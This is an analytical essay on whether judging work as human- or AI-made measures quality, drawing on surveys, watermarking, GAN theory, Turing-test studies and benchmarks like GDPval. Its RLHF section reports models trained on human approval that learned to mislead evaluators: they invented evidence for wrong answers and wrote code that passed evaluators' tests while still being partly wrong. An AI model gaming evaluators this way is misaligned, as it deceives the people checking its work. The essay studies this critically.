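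Much of programmers' concern about AI authorship is about responsibility. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. About 65% said they initially trust the AI-generated ones less, while 24% trust both equally and 11% trust the AI-generated ones more.

| Respondents' answers | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
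|---|---|---|
| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change while part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a summary of which parts AI generated | 11.7% | 35.6% |
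| Want a statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents' technical reasons for stopping a review were nearly the same for AI and human pull requests. About 47% would stop either kind for missing or weak tests. But twice as many would stop an AI's pull request as a human's because nobody clearly owned it. Naming someone to maintain the code wasn't enough, since only about 13% listed that among the most useful information for either kind. Respondents wanted somebody to say that they understood the change and could defend it.

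Code reviewers normally learn a lot by asking the author. In the survey, 71% said they would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, but only 50% would ask the person who prompted the AI. That person may not know why the code works as it does. One respondent wrote that with AI code "there's no author intent to appeal to".

The survey records what people say they do, and putting the two kinds of pull request side by side may have encouraged respondents to report a difference. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested actual judgments in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. At Microsoft, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message disclosed that the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

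In a study at Microsoft, disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.07 standard deviations. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company found a penalty of 0.31, almost all of it from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. Among the Microsoft participants, 98% used AI to write code, which could explain why they didn't hold it against others.

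Some of the engineers may also have missed the disclosure, which appeared without highlighting in a short message. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the message disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when the message said the author hadn't used it. So some engineers noticed, but nobody knows how many, because Butler and colleagues didn't ask. The result narrowly rules out an average penalty as large as 0.31. But if a third of the engineers overlooked the disclosure, the others could have applied a penalty of that size and the average would still fall within the study's margin of error.

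The engineers did judge the same code less readable and less secure when a junior had supposedly written it. This is a clear bias, since they had the code in front of them. Their lower rating of the junior's competence is easier to defend, because a job title is some evidence of skill beyond one piece of code.

The Microsoft result is compatible with the survey. The disclosure in Butler and colleagues' study named a human author who had used AI as a tool, so somebody was still responsible for the code. Rahman and colleagues asked about pull requests that AI had largely produced, and reviewers were often unsure who was responsible for those.

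### What the piece itself doesn't carry

Some artists openly copy other people's works and exhibit the copies as their own art. In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) argues that these artists are still authors because they bear the ultimate responsibility for what they are trying to do, whereas the nature of forgery sets a forger's main aims. A forger's copy and an artist's copy might look the same, so on this account authorship depends on more than the finished object.

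Provenance, the record of who or what made a piece, how, and from what sources, serves a similar purpose for ordinary work. For the knee patient's note, it would include the recording of the visit, the name and version of the scribe, the patient's consent to being recorded, and the doctor who checked and signed the draft. Without the recording, a colleague could check the note only by asking the doctor or the patient, and would first need a reason to ask.

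Provenance also shows what people may do with a piece. A programmer might write a short function from scratch or copy it from a project whose licence requires anyone who distributes the code to share their own. The two versions could be identical, but only the copied one comes with that requirement. Similarly, a photograph can't show whether the person in it agreed to appear in an advertisement.

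The record is especially valuable when someone discovers a fault. If a hospital learns that one version of its AI scribe often leaves out allergies, it can use the record to find and check every note that version drafted. Without the record, staff would have to pick out those notes by reading, and they would miss many because the notes pass as human, so users depend on the record more as AI work becomes harder to recognise.

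Rahman and colleagues point out, however, that a record of how someone made a change doesn't show that anyone checked it. A note can come with a complete and truthful record of how it was written and still omit the penicillin.

### Signed records and watermarks

One of the two main kinds of tool for recording that AI made a piece is a signed content record that travels with the file. The best-known standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and users see it under the name Content Credentials.

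A camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes a statement, such as "this program generated this image on this date". It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key made the statement and that the file hasn't changed since.

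A signed record of a piece's origin doesn't prove that what it states is true. Someone could photograph an AI picture on a good screen, and the camera would correctly sign a record stating that it had taken a photograph. A missing record proves even less, because many websites remove such data when people upload a file, screenshots don't copy it, and most human work never had any.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the piece itself, so it can survive copying. In one common design for text, the model uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and favours one group. Readers don't notice, but a program with the key can count how many words come from the favoured group.

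If the model picks favoured words 70% of the time, a 200-word text will contain about 140 of them. Text without the watermark should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, and has less than a one in ten million chance of reaching 140. In a 20-word text, the model would use about 14 favoured words, and about 6% of unmarked texts contain at least that many, so watermarks are much better evidence for an essay than for a one-line comment. They are also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a clinic note full of standard phrases.

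A strong watermark shows that the text probably came from a model that uses that key. It doesn't show who prompted the model, whether anyone checked the result or whether the text is accurate. Rewriting the text can remove the watermark, and many models add none, so text without one may still be AI-made. Detectors like the one Rouhizadeh and colleagues trained on clinical reports don't need a watermark, but they rely on patterns in a model's style, which may change with the next version.

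### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the user's input, are exempt.

Organisations and professionals who use the systems must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Rahman and colleagues' reviewers similarly wanted somebody to answer for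 the code.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, while leaving the date for visible disclosure unchanged.

The text rule doesn't apply to private messages. Alex can send a friend an AI-written thank-you note without saying AI wrote it, and a machine-readable mark will make no difference unless the friend thinks to check for one.

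## What happens when systems are optimised to pass?

Developers can use judges' verdicts to change a system as well as to assess it. They may keep the version whose work judges most often take for human, or train a model automatically to get that verdict. The features judges notice then improve, but faults they miss can remain, and some get worse because they help the work pass.

Suppose a developer has two versions of an AI scribe that differ only when the recording is unclear. The cautious version writes "allergies not established", and the smooth version writes "no drug allergies". Doctors rarely write "allergies not established", so judges learn to recognise the cautious version's notes as AI work. A developer who wants the notes to pass will keep the smooth version. The judges' accuracy drops, and a doctor who reads the knee patient's note no longer gets a warning to ask about penicillin.

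Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. A human-sounding note may be some evidence of a careful author if nobody has worked on making it sound human, but it is much weaker evidence if a developer has tried twenty versions and kept the one that passes most often.

### Training against an ideal judge

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator, which judges its work, to the police. For each piece x, the discriminator outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following number and the generator to lower it:

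V = (average of log D(x) over human pieces) + (average of log[1 − D(x)] over AI pieces)

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out where this contest leads if the discriminator is as good as possible. Let h(x) be how often people produce the piece x, and a(x) how often the generator does. The piece contributes h(x) log D(x) + a(x) log[1 − D(x)] to V, which is largest when:

D(x) = h(x) / [h(x) + a(x)]

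For example, suppose 10% of doctors' notes list a drug allergy but only 1% of an AI scribe's notes do, and the notes are otherwise alike. The best discriminator gives a note with an allergy a 0.10/0.11 = 91% chance of being human, and a note without one about a 48% chance. The generator can lower V by listing allergies more often, until it lists them in 10% of notes and the discriminator gives every note a 50% chance of being human.

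With the best discriminator in place, V simplifies to:

V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the human and AI distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore reaches the lowest possible V only by producing every piece exactly as often as people do, at which point no judge of single pieces could beat chance.

Even this ideal result does not make the notes accurate. A scribe that lists allergies in 10% of its notes may list them for the wrong patients. Preventing this would require giving the discriminator each note together with the recording of the visit. An exact match would then make the scribe as accurate as the doctors about anything in the recording, though the scribe would also repeat their mistakes at the same rate.

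The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that the generator can produce any distribution. Neither assumption holds in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues updated the discriminator only once for each generator update, because training it fully each time would take too much computation. They also warned that training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator could make the generator's output less varied.

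### What a limited judge lets through

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that the guarantee fails when the discriminator is limited in size. The generator can then reduce the discriminator to guessing while the AI work remains very different from the human work.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a judge can check k yes-or-no features of a note, such as whether it mentions penicillin or is longer than 200 words. The judge notices only if the share of notes with some feature is more than five points away from the human share. A "generator" that has memorised m real notes, picked at random, and repeats them has at least a 95% chance of getting past this judge if:

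m ≥ ln(2k/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

About 2,100 memorised notes are enough to get past a judge who can check 1,000 features, and about 3,500 are enough for a judge who can check a million. Every note would be genuine and well written, but would describe a different person's knee.

Arora and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks. The number of examples that a generator must memorise to fool a discriminator grows only slightly faster than the number of adjustable values in the discriminator. A bigger discriminator therefore helps, but it can still miss most of the variety in human work if that variety is large enough. The small number of distinct faces that Arora and Zhang estimated for two generators suggests that this also happens in practice.

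More recent theory has the same limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives conditions under which some generator fools every discriminator in a restricted class. It adds that the theorem doesn't show whether the outputs look good, or whether the contest captures everything that matters about the human work.

People are limited judges too, usually because of time or knowledge rather than size. Training a system on their verdicts doesn't reward improvements they can't check.

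### Errors on purpose

Turing suggested that a machine should get some sums wrong on purpose, an early example of optimising to pass. The program that won the first Loebner contest in 1991 made deliberate typing errors. *The Economist* called this "artificial stupidity" and saw little point in making a computer type badly.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001, claims to be a 13-year-old boy from Odesa. This persona excuses nearly every mistake, because judges expect such a boy to have imperfect English and gaps in general knowledge. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, explained that a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing".

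At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, 10 of 30 judges (33%) took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a person after five-minute conversations. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed the Turing test. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time, and Warwick treated that prediction as a pass mark. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

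Goostman's persona as a 13-year-old from Odesa changed what judges expected but didn't make the program more capable. A stricter test would have compared it with real 13-year-olds from Odesa, who can answer questions it got wrong, such as how many legs a camel has.

Modern language models do much better, but they also depend on a persona. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 126 students and 158 online participants play five-minute games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which was human. The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

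| Model | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of its games, and GPT-4o without a persona won 21%.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without adding any knowledge of the world. It supplied instructions on how to behave, which GPT-4.5 had not inferred from the instruction to seem human. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models in an earlier study, so they had already optimised a little against judges. The main study used new games, so its figures are fair estimates for the chosen persona, but not for a typical prompt.

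The interrogators were right only 27% of the time, well below chance, so a 73% success rate isn't indistinguishability either. SlideForge's slides may have misled judges in the same way, but this sample is large enough to be convincing. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a speaker fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and a program can fit that idea better than real people do.

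Their evidence for Llama 3.1 is weaker. They count it as passing because its win rate was not significantly below 50%. Among the students, it won 45% of 108 games, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%, so students may sometimes have been able to recognise it.

The interrogators rarely tested the models' abilities. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons they gave for a verdict was that the human didn't know something, so a model that answers hard questions well is more likely to lose. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew.

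Jones and Bergen doubt that simple tricks can explain the whole result, because a program must seem more human than the real person it competes with. This is a fair point about conversation, since ELIZA could not have beaten people by adding slang. But nobody had coached the human players, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

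Extra time did not help the interrogators. In a second study, 205 people played 15-minute games, and GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games. Llama 3.1 won 56%, the same as before, and ELIZA won 17%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, judges did better the longer they talked to a Llama model, so the effect of time may depend on the model's instructions or on what people ask.

### Copying only the easy part

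Some researchers have considered imitation as a way to make AI safe. In 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed a "copycat" system that predicts what its user would do and does the same. This is appealing because the system should never do anything its user wouldn't do. But Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that most realistic systems can copy only some of what people do, and that their closest imitation may be useless.

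In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over just as a person does. People would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but no human does that, so the robot can act like a human only by knocking them over.

The table shows the results of the formulas for the best judge and for V in this example. The judge sees one attempt and says whether the person or the robot made it.

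| How often the robot fails | Best judge's accuracy | V (training lowers this) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0.00 |
| 5% | 97.5% | −0.07 |
| 50% | 97.5% | −0.17 |
| Always | 97.5% | −0.20 |

A robot that fails 5% of the time does no better on the judge's accuracy than one that always fails. The GAN objective is worse, because V keeps falling as the robot fails more often. Training to minimise V would therefore produce a robot that knocks the blocks over every time, although it could have stacked them.

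Suppose most doctors' clinic notes on knee pain include a detailed assessment, but a few hurried doctors write only "knee pain, continue ibuprofen". A model that can't write a convincing detailed assessment can copy the short version perfectly. Training it to pass as a doctor may teach it to write only short notes, even if it could have written a clumsy but useful assessment.

Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a related problem, using a video game as an example. If only human players collect stars, a program that tries to tell humans from AIs may learn to treat any player who collects one as human. An AI trained to fool that program will chase stars it can't collect. It may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human score in other ways.

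*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a solution in which the human becomes easier to imitate. The person must still complete the task, but tries to look like the AI, while the AI tries to look like the person. In the example with blocks, the person would slow down to ten seconds so that the robot could copy a success. The method works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. It would fail, for example, if the task were to cross a room and the person could only walk and the AI could only crawl.

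The proposal also requires a judge that can distinguish success from failure, which for the knee note means a judge with the recording.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six arguments that an advanced system trained to copy people could cause human extinction. They may be right about the danger without contradicting Christiano about usefulness, since his robot harms nobody but fails to stack any blocks.

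### Training on approval

It can be much easier to train a language model to copy a style than to copy the ability behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the smaller models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had gained little factual accuracy on topics the training examples didn't cover.

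Developers also train models on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, the training can reward those too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

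The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. The general one had learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the specific one from people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because in a pilot study the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

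| Before and after training | Questions, general reward | Questions, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The answers became more convincing but hardly any more correct. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The question-answering model learned to select or invent evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and still partly wrong, but it passed the evaluators' tests and contained fewer of the common mistakes they looked for.

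The results show that training can have this effect, but not how common it is. Both models were small by the standards of 2024. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the standard version of Llama 2, the question-answering model, can read only about 4,100 at once. Unless the researchers worked around this limit, the model could not have read a typical passage in full. It would then have had little chance to become more accurate, and persuasion would have been the easiest way to raise its reward. A model that could read the whole passage might have learned to find the right answers instead.

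The programming reward was also unusually narrow. Rewarding a program for passing all of its tests, about 34 on average, would have encouraged correct code much more strongly.

### A model trained on one author's books

The best evidence that work can become both more human and better comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both groups wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers received $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

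The researchers gave three AI models the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample excerpts by the author they were to imitate and a description of what should happen in the new excerpt. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, except for the original passages that the new excerpts would imitate. To do this, they cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to write the excerpt from its description.

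Blinded readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs. Some readers were the expert writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 were college-educated members of the public. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it.

The study reports odds ratios, which can make the preferences seem larger than they were. For example, its ratio of 8.16 for experts judging style means that they chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, not eight times as often as the human one. The ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. The table converts the other ratios in the same way.

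| Readers and question | Chose AI when it had only instructions | Chose AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Fine-tuning turned the experts' clear preference for human writing into a modest preference for the AI's. After fine-tuning, they favoured the AI's writing in about 52% to 63% of quality judgments (95% interval). Readers as a whole preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result did not depend on a few of them.

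Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder for programs to detect. Pangram, the commercial detector that did well in Russell and colleagues' study, flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone, 3% of those by fine-tuned models, and none of the human excerpts. The 3% is probably one excerpt, because each of the 30 fine-tuned models contributed only one. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

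Nobody asked the readers who had written the excerpts, so the study doesn't show how well people could have recognised the AI's. Nor does it show that detection is impossible. A detector trained on excerpts by such fine-tuned models might find patterns that Pangram missed, as detectors trained on matching code and medical reports did. (Companies also sell tools for disguising AI text as human writing.)

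The improvement in quality seems to come partly from the same changes that reduced detection, such as removing clichés, which can both suggest an AI author and weaken the writing. Among the excerpts written from instructions alone, experts tended to prefer those with lower detector scores, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer made a significant difference.

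The study has a narrow scope. A 450-word excerpt can't show whether a model can sustain a plot, and the instructions supplied the content. The human writers were imitating someone else's style, which they wouldn't do in their own novels. Still, the comparison was demanding, and the readers included people who judge writing professionally. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

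### When more human also means better

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the author's actual words, not to fool readers or detectors. Passing Pangram was a side effect. This matters because a reader's verdict reflects only what the reader notices, while the text also contains everything else the author put on the page, including rhythms that few readers could describe.

The choice of authors also mattered, because the fine-tuned models learned from books by prize-winning novelists and so improved by becoming more like their examples. The same training on hurried clinic letters would produce letters that also read as hurried. The AI beat the graduate writers, but this doesn't show that it surpassed the novelists, because nobody compared the quality of its writing with theirs.

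Almost everything that makes a short piece of fiction good is on the page, but the accuracy of a clinic note depends on a patient the reader can't see. Training on notes alone would teach an AI scribe that "no drug allergies" is usually a safe thing to write. Training on notes together with recordings would encourage it to mention that penicillin gave a patient hives, since doctors who heard this usually wrote it down.

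But the recordings don't contain everything the doctors knew. Suppose 60% of knee patients have swelling, which the doctor sees and writes down but nobody mentions aloud. A scribe whose notes statistically match the doctors' will report swelling in 60% of them, but the recordings don't show which patients have it. The scribe will be wrong about 48% of patients, missing swelling in 24% and inventing it in another 24%. A judge with both the note and the recording could not tell its work from a doctor's. This may be one reason the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested listed examination findings for telephone calls.

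The scribe could avoid these errors by leaving the line about swelling blank for the doctor to fill in. Judges would soon learn that a blank line means an AI wrote the note.

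## What should be measured instead, and when is the test still useful?

A human-or-AI test measures the right thing when the work is meant to stand in for a person, unlike a clinic note, whose reader doesn't benefit from it sounding human. The evaluator still has to choose suitable judges and decide which differences matter.

### When passing as human is the goal

Medical students sometimes practise on simulated patients. The best judges of a simulated patient are clinicians who often see people with the condition, and they should be free to ask it questions. A difference from real patients matters only if it would teach students something false. Real patients forget dates, play down their drinking and mention a penicillin reaction only in passing, so a program that gives a full history in reply to one question makes taking a history look too easy. Typing speed doesn't matter, and evaluators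 can hide it. Simulated users for testing software have a similar aim. BEAGLE, which imitates beginner programmers, is useful only if it makes the mistakes real students make, about as often as they do.

Synthetic data are artificial records that researchers can analyse when, for example, privacy rules stop a hospital from sharing real ones. People are poor judges of them, because every record can look normal while the whole set has too few diabetics. A trained detector does better. If the best possible judge of single records could be right only 52% of the time, the total variation distance would be 0.04, and any percentage calculated from the synthetic records would be within four points of the real one. No detector can prove that the difference is this small, so researchers should also run their intended analysis on a sample of real records and compare the results. They also need to check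 for copied records, because a program that repeated real patients' records would pass perfectly while revealing private information.

Players should judge a video game character while they play, because someone who reads a single line of dialogue can't tell whether the character will keep repeating it. Players don't have to believe that a person is typing, but if they burn down an inn, they expect the innkeeper to remember it. Factual errors may even help if the innkeeper is supposed to be badly informed.

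Researchers also use human-or-AI tests to estimate how easily AI could deceive people, for example with a message that claims to come from a relative. Low accuracy is then a bad result. The judges should resemble the likely victims, and they shouldn't know beforehand that AI is involved, because a warning makes people more alert than usual. The AI messages should be the ones a fraudster would pick, not a random sample. Average accuracy is less useful than the share of AI messages that people believe. A fraudster who sends 100,000 messages deceives 500 people even if only 0.5% of the recipients believe them.

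### Asking raters to guess after they have scored

Researchers can use a human-or-AI test to check whether raters in a quality study were really blinded. They collect all the quality ratings first, then ask the raters whether a human or an AI made each piece. If raters guess well, their beliefs about who made each piece may have affected their ratings, even though nobody showed them a label.

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because patients who know they got the real drug may report feeling better. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare three ways to measure how well blinding worked. Bang's index, from 2004, gives each group its own value:

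Bang's index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

"Don't know" answers count towards the total but are neither correct nor wrong. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if there are as many correct guesses as wrong ones. Researchers often accept values within 0.2 or 0.3 of zero, although these limits are rules of thumb.

In one of the trials that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues analyse, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI program or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist), then guessed which had made each one.

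| Who made the interpretation | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Didn't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | 0.07 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | 0.09 |

For the AI's interpretations, the index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07. Both values are well within the usual limits.

Bang's index can mislead when most people lean towards the same answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients given real acupuncture and 36 of 45 given a sham version believed theirs was real. The two groups guessed almost alike, so their beliefs can't explain much of any difference in how they felt. Yet Bang's index is 0.50 for the real acupuncture group and −0.60 for the sham group, which looks like a failure of blinding. The Simple index, proposed in 2024, is the share of the treated group who guess "real"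 minus the share of the sham group who do, here 75% − 80%, or −0.05.

In a human-or-AI test, the Simple index is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. For the cardiologists it is 56.6% − 42.2%, or 0.14.

H − F also gives a rough estimate of how far raters' guesses could have distorted their ratings. Suppose that believing AI made a piece lowers its rating by b, whether or not the belief is correct. The AI's average then falls by H × b and the human average by F × b, so the AI's average drops by about (H − F) × b relative to the human one. Abel and Johnson found a penalty of 0.28 standard deviations for a story labelled as ChatGPT's. H − F was 0.14 for the cardiologists, so a penalty of that size would shift their comparison by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

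A high H − F can arise without a label effect, because raters may have guessed "AI" when they thought a note was bad. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps to separate these cases. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* did this by having patients guess their treatment and give their reasons. A rater who writes "AI, because of the odd headings" probably wasn't reacting to quality. Showing the same pieces to different raters with randomly chosen labels, as *Bot or not* did, measures b more directly.

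### Experts compare professional work in GDPval

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is the main example of a blinded comparison between AI and professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page plan of a touring band's microphones and speakers. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

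Graders from the same occupation receive the request, any reference files and unlabelled versions of the work, then rank the versions. Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks for this. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human expert's work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

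The best of the seven models in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This overstates how close it was to the experts, because ties count in its favour. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% and have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. A model as good as the experts would therefore have a rate of 50% plus half the share of ties.

By April 2026 the best models were well past that point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if a fifth of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it would still have won about 65% and lost about 15%.

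Later results mostly rank models against one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks and turns blind comparisons between models into Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has 1600. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model. The models in second and third place, at 1857 and 1856, are well within its margin of error of 26 points. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published when the company released its next models in July, also gave Elo ratings instead of a win-or-tie rate. Such ratings can't show how far ahead of professionals the models now are.

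GDPval's blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because they didn't want to alter the work. Asking the graders to guess the source after each comparison would show how much the clues matter.

It is also unclear how well GDPval predicts what people find useful. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that company departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of advanced models more. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, which is too few to tell whether the relationship is strong or absent (the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69).

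### What a preference leaves out

A win rate treats all losses alike, whether the fault is an ugly font or a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore had experts look again at the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. Most often, GPT-5's version was acceptable but weaker than the human one. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its work was rated catastrophic. The true share could be higher, because graders may have preferred GPT-5's version in some comparisons without noticing a catastrophic error in it. There is also no human rate to compare the 1.8% with.

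Such errors can cancel out the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's work on a task costs $361 and that checking a model's version costs $86. If the expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the average cost is:

$1 + $86 + 61% × $361 ≈ $307

This saves $54 per task, but as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, that figure leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If the person checking misses half of these mistakes, about 0.9% of tasks will still contain one. An average cost of about $6,000 per missed mistake then cancels the saving.

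Checking also takes time. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the experts, but only 1.12 times as fast once checking and redoing were included. With GPT-4o, the process was slower than having the expert do everything. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to check a model's version, so trying the model saves time only if it succeeds on more than 109/404, or 27%, of tasks. At GPT-5.5's rate of 85%, the process would take about 170 minutes, including 109 minutes of checking.

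Graders may also reward work for looking good. On another benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the highest rating of any model for presentation. But when judges marked the work against a list of requirements, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42% and Claude Fable 5 scored 56%.

Each of these gaps calls for its own measure:

| What judges of single pieces can miss | What to measure |
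|---|---|
| False or missing facts | Errors found by checking the piece against its source |
| Rare but serious errors | Error rates weighted by harm, for AI and for people |
| Errors that users will overlook | The share of planted errors that users find |
| Sameness | Variety across a set, compared with a human set |
| Work left for the user | Time to review and repair |

Checking against a source has to cover what is missing as well as what is wrong. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives a tax example. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An AI agent correctly said that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell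 through.

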